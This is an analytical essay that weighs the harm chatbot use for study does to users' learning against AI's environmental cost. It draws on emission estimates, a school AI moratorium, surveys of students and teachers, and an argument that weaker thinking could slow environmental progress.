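Learning looks like the more pressing concern for most people who use chatbots for study, judging by the size of the harm, how much control they have over it and how direct the evidence is. The environmental concern is stronger when we consider who bears the harm and whether they consented. Counting how many considerations favor each side would be a mistake, because consent may matter far more than the quality of the evidence, or may matter only above a certain level of harm.

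### Learning first

The best argument for putting learning first is that a student who writes her own essay gets all of the benefit, whatever her classmates do. A student at St. Olaf College made the case for effort by saying "you would not take a forklift to the gym". A student who skips a chatbot question to protect the climate produces an expected benefit that is real but minute, and it is spread over people she will never meet. Someone with a fixed amount of willpower therefore does more good by using it on how she learns.

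This argument assumes that the user wants to improve their own skills. Consider a retired engineer who asks a chatbot to translate letters from a cousin in Poland. She knows she would pick up some Polish by using a dictionary, but she doesn't want to learn it and accepts the loss. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do anything, and here it isn't much of a reason even for friendly advice. The only objection left is the electricity the chatbot uses, so that concern weighs more in her case, although it is weak.

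A loss can still matter even if the person accepted it. A trainee accountant may cheerfully let AI do all her bookkeeping exercises at 22 and regret it at 40. Her consent means she has wronged nobody, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller, so a friend would still have good reason to warn her. She can also consent only for herself. If clients will rely on her to spot errors in the accounts, her loss of skill affects them too.

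Putting learning first is therefore good advice for people who need the skill, but it doesn't work as a general ranking because many adults use AI for tasks they have no reason to get better at.

### Can convenience outweigh harm to others?

People who put the environment first can say that comparing the sizes of the two harms misses the point. A man who saves an hour by driving across his neighbour's vegetables can't justify it by saying that the hour was worth more than the vegetables, because they weren't his to destroy. Likewise, a user may give up as much of her own learning as she likes, but she may not harm somebody else's health for her own convenience. On this view, harm to others is a matter of justice and comes before harm to oneself, which is a matter of prudence. The view is especially persuasive when the people harmed are poorer than the user and get nothing from the request.

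On the strict version, any harm to others, however small, outranks any harm to oneself. If the student writes her essay herself, her laptop draws 30 watts for perhaps three hours, which emits 36 grams at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the chatbot writes it and she shuts the laptop after ten minutes, the total is about 2.5 grams. The strict version therefore implies, strangely, that she should hand in the chatbot's essay. It also implies that she should not turn on a lamp to read by where the grid burns gas.

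A defender could say that harm to others takes priority only once it is serious enough for them to complain about. That seems right, but applying this threshold to each person's total harm would excuse almost everyone who only chats. The defender could instead give harm to others extra weight without giving it absolute priority. Suppose a dollar of damage to a stranger counts a hundred times as much as a dollar's loss to oneself. Asking 20 questions a day for a year then counts as $19 of harm, which a useful chatbot can still justify. The developer's agents count as $3,800 of harm, and she would have to think hard about whether the work is worth that much. Even with this high weighting, the essay's emissions count as about a cent of harm, compared with $20 of lost learning.

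Justice still matters in one respect. If the user ought not to impose the harm, she owes something to the people who suffer it, even when using AI is worthwhile overall. For the developer, removing 200 kilograms of CO2 a year would cost about $200 at $1,000 a tonne. Improving her own skills would not settle that debt, however much it benefited her.

### Is there an order at all?

A third group can reply that neither concern always comes first. Emissions depend on how much computing a task takes and what powers it, while the effect on learning depends on what the user already knows and what she does with the answer. A beginner and an expert can send the same request and cause the same emissions, but only the beginner misses useful practice.

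The two harms can often be compared in a single case, even though there is no exact way to convert a stranger's health into a student's understanding of algebra. Some would say that this lack of a conversion rules out any comparison, but people may be unable to say how many hours of study a life is worth and still be sure that a term's algebra matters more than half a gram of CO2e. An exact conversion is needed only when the harms are about equally important, and for most ordinary requests they aren't.

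Institutions can face this kind of conflict. De Fine Licht imagines a university that has a duty not to contribute to environmental damage and a duty to educate its students, whom a ban on AI might put at a disadvantage. He thinks someone who finds the arguments on both sides equally strong would see a genuine dilemma. Learning counts in favour of AI in his example, though elsewhere it counts against it. But a dilemma requires both duties to be strong, and Garland and Heneghan's model implies that AI emissions do less than eight cents' worth of damage per student each year, which makes the environmental duty too weak to create a dilemma on its own.

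The most convincing of the three views is that the order of the concerns depends on the case, but people who accept it have to look at each case before they know what to do.

### Pupils

De Fine Licht classes harm to students' learning as self-regarding, meaning that it falls on the people who use AI. That description fits a university student who chooses for herself, but not a ten-year-old whose school gives her a chatbot. She has to attend by law, adults pick the software, and she is too young to judge what she might lose. If the chatbot makes her learn less, the school has harmed someone else. The usual reason for treating lost learning as a private matter no longer applies, and both concerns become questions of what adults owe to others.

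In September 2026 New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI that pupils use themselves. It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of those in the city's public schools. Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Los Angeles has also adopted major restrictions, and links both decisions to worries about relying too much on technology.

Environmental costs could hardly have justified the New York decision. If each of those children would otherwise have asked generative AI 20 short questions on each of 180 school days, the questions would have caused about 300 tonnes of CO2e emissions a year. At $190 a tonne, that is about $57,000 of damage, or ten cents per child. A change in what the children learn, for better or worse, would matter far more.

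However, there is the least evidence on learning for these children. A temporary ban can be a sensible response if the city uses the time to test supervised tutoring tools. If the city simply waits, the ban may deprive some children of useful help without anyone finding out.

Children will also live with the climate for longer than the adults who decide for them, so they have a larger stake in it. That is a good reason for a school to buy clean power or run fewer buses, but it gives little support to a rule about chatbots.

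### Four uses

The table compares four uses of AI, assuming emissions of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and damage of $190 a tonne. The energy values come from Bahi, except the one for the essay, which is scaled up from a short answer.

| Use | Energy (Wh) | Emissions (g CO2e) | Climate damage | What the user may lose | Larger concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a pupil's essay | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 cents | The practice the essay was for | Learning |
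| An expert's quick query | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.003 cents | Almost nothing | Neither |
| A short video made for fun | 124 | 50 | 1 cent | Usually nothing | Environment |
| A day of coding agents | 2,150 | 860 | 16 cents | Depends on the developer | Either |

The pupil's essay is the clearest case for putting learning first. Having a chatbot write it does negligible damage to the climate, but the teacher set the essay so that the pupil would have to work out an argument. If he writes his own draft and has the chatbot criticise it instead, this may cause more emissions, but he keeps most of the practice.

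The expert might be a pharmacist who asks for the usual name of a drug she knows under another brand. She can tell whether the answer is plausible and would gain nothing from looking it up the slow way. The environmental harm is the only reason against her query, so in a sense it ranks first, but it is so small that any real use for the answer outweighs it. She would have more reason to worry if she began to rely on the chatbot for judgments she used to make herself.

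The video produces more emissions, but the learning concern usually doesn't apply, because few people who generate a clip of a dancing cat were planning to film one. It would apply to a film student. One cent of damage is still very little, but the estimate for video is the least certain in the table, and people often generate several versions before they get one they like. Ten attempts at the top of Bahi's range, 944 Wh each, would emit nearly 4 kilograms, about four times as much as a year of 20 questions a day.

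A day of using coding agents can raise both concerns. For a junior programmer, learning probably comes first, given that the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less with an AI assistant. A senior developer who hands over familiar, routine work loses less, so the 860 grams may be her better reason to cut back. Neither can be sure which concern should weigh more, because nobody has tested how months of working with agents affect a programmer's skills.

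Generating the pupil's essay, where the loss of learning is clearest, emits less than a thousandth as much as the day of using agents. The two concerns also have different remedies. Switching to a smaller model cuts the junior programmer's emissions but doesn't help her learn. To protect her learning, she may also write the difficult parts herself and ask the agent to explain the rest.

### What surveys say

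Few surveys allow a comparison of the two concerns, and their results differ. At St. Olaf College, 28% of students' comments raised the environment and 48% raised the loss of learning. Some raised both, including one that called AI "incredibly destructive for our brains and the environment". But the college had asked for thoughts about AI "for learning", which invites comments about learning.

In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll of UK undergraduates, 23% were put off AI by its environmental impact, and 20% said they were less likely to use it because they would learn more without it. With a margin of error of about three points, the two concerns are effectively tied. Another 19% said they were more likely to use AI because they learned more with it.

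Other student surveys are less helpful. Advance HE, a British higher education charity, reports that more than half of the students it surveyed said ethical and environmental threats discouraged them from using AI, but this figure combines the environment with every other ethical objection. *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026) describes a survey of about 60 students in which 32% worried about critical thinking and communication. Respondents raised the environment only when they could write in their own concerns. One student wrote that AI increases energy consumption "when it should be radically reduced in society".

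Harvard Business School's *Quantifying and Closing the AI Sustainability Awareness Gap at HBS* (2026) shows how much the weight people give to AI's environmental impact depends on the question they are asked. It covers only 60 MBA students, 45% of whom were worried about that impact. The students ranked data centres and AI training second among pressing environmental issues. But they ranked sustainability fifth among the risks of AI, behind job losses, misinformation, privacy and bias, and last of eight criteria for choosing an AI tool.

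Many teachers worry that AI weakens students' thinking skills. Rakisheva, Lindgren and Verschueren's *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?* surveyed nearly 900 schoolteachers in late 2025 and found that 90% were concerned that AI may reduce students' critical thinking. An NPR/Ipsos poll reported by K-12 Dive found that 54% of teachers thought AI was making critical thinking harder to develop. In *State of education*, a 2026 survey by the British teachers' union NEU, 66% of secondary teachers said they had seen a decline first-hand, more than twice the share among primary teachers.

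American academics gave similar answers. In Elon University and AAC&U's *The AI Challenge* (2026), an unscientific survey of 1,057 of them, 90% expected AI to diminish students' critical thinking at least to some extent. The question listed nine possible effects on students' academic lives, none of them environmental. Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* reports that many respondents still thought it vital for higher education to stress AI's ethical, environmental and social consequences.

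The two best figures for the general public come from different polls. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 56% were worried about becoming unable to think for themselves, second only to job losses among 20 possible harms. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. These figures don't show that the environment worries more people, because Anthropic's test was stricter. Its respondents first picked out the harms that concerned them personally and only then rated their worry. The public is also divided on whether AI weakens thinking at all. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 38% expected it to make people worse at solving problems and 29% expected it to make them better.

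Better surveys would still not settle which concern should weigh more, because worry is a poor guide to the size of a harm. AP-NORC's respondents were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about that of meat production or air travel, although one return flight across America emits as much as centuries of ordinary chatbot use. Worry about dependence on AI is also a poor guide. When Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow, only about a fifth of those worried about dependence expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

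People also notice the harms in front of them. A teacher reads her pupils' essays every week but never sees a data centre, so her answer to a poll is some evidence about learning and almost none about emissions. Polls of students, teachers or American adults also leave out most of the people who will suffer from climate change. Those people haven't consented to the harm just because the people who benefit from AI say it matters less.

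### Would weaker thinking slow environmental progress?

Williams (2025), in *Generative AI's Other Environmental Problem*, published on Georgetown University's law site, challenges the idea that the two concerns are separate. In outline, the argument is:

1. Solving environmental problems takes scientific understanding, new ideas, collaboration and public support.
2. Relying too much on generative AI may weaken all of these.
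3. AI can't make up for the loss, because it imitates its training data and any novelty it produces will be "modest, at best".
4. Too much reliance on AI may therefore make environmental problems harder to solve.

The first step is plausible. To support the second, Williams cites a study in which scientists who used AI published 67% more papers and received more than three times as many citations, while the range of topics they studied narrowed. Scientists who adopt new tools may have been more productive anyway, and the study covers AI in research generally, not only chatbots. The narrowing is a reasonable worry, but whether it slows work on the environment depends on which topics scientists drop. Williams also uses Kosmyna and colleagues' brain recordings to suggest that AI users will make fewer connections between disciplines, but that experiment was too small and too hard to interpret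 to support that conclusion.

The point about collaboration is stronger. Suppose 100 engineers each estimate how high a flood wall should be, and each is wrong by about 50 centimetres in a random direction. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average will typically be off by only about 5 centimetres. If they all ask the same chatbot and accept an answer that is 50 centimetres too low, the average will be too low by the same amount. Williams cites an experiment in which short stories written with AI were individually more creative but more like one another. But the danger depends on people copying the answer. An engineer who uses the chatbot to look for mistakes in her own estimate may make the group more accurate.

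The claim about public support has the least evidence. Williams argues that people who confide in chatbots instead of each other will become less empathetic and less willing to protect the environment, but cites no study showing this.

The third step is out of date because AI systems now produce original research results and may be able to compensate for some loss of human inventiveness. A lack of new ideas may not be the main obstacle, since energy companies often don't have the digital skills to adopt tools that already work. AI could worsen this skills shortage if engineers stop learning the basics, or ease it if it helps them learn faster.

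Williams compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from using a shared resource but their combined use ruins it. Here the resource is society's ability to think about its problems. If the comparison is right, lost learning is partly a harm to others, and people who put the environment first have a reason of their own to care about it. But one user's share of that harm may be as tiny as her share of the emissions, and nobody has estimated it. The argument is strongest for people whose judgment others depend on. A hydrologist who can no longer tell when a flood model is wrong could do far more environmental damage than the electricity used to answer her questions.
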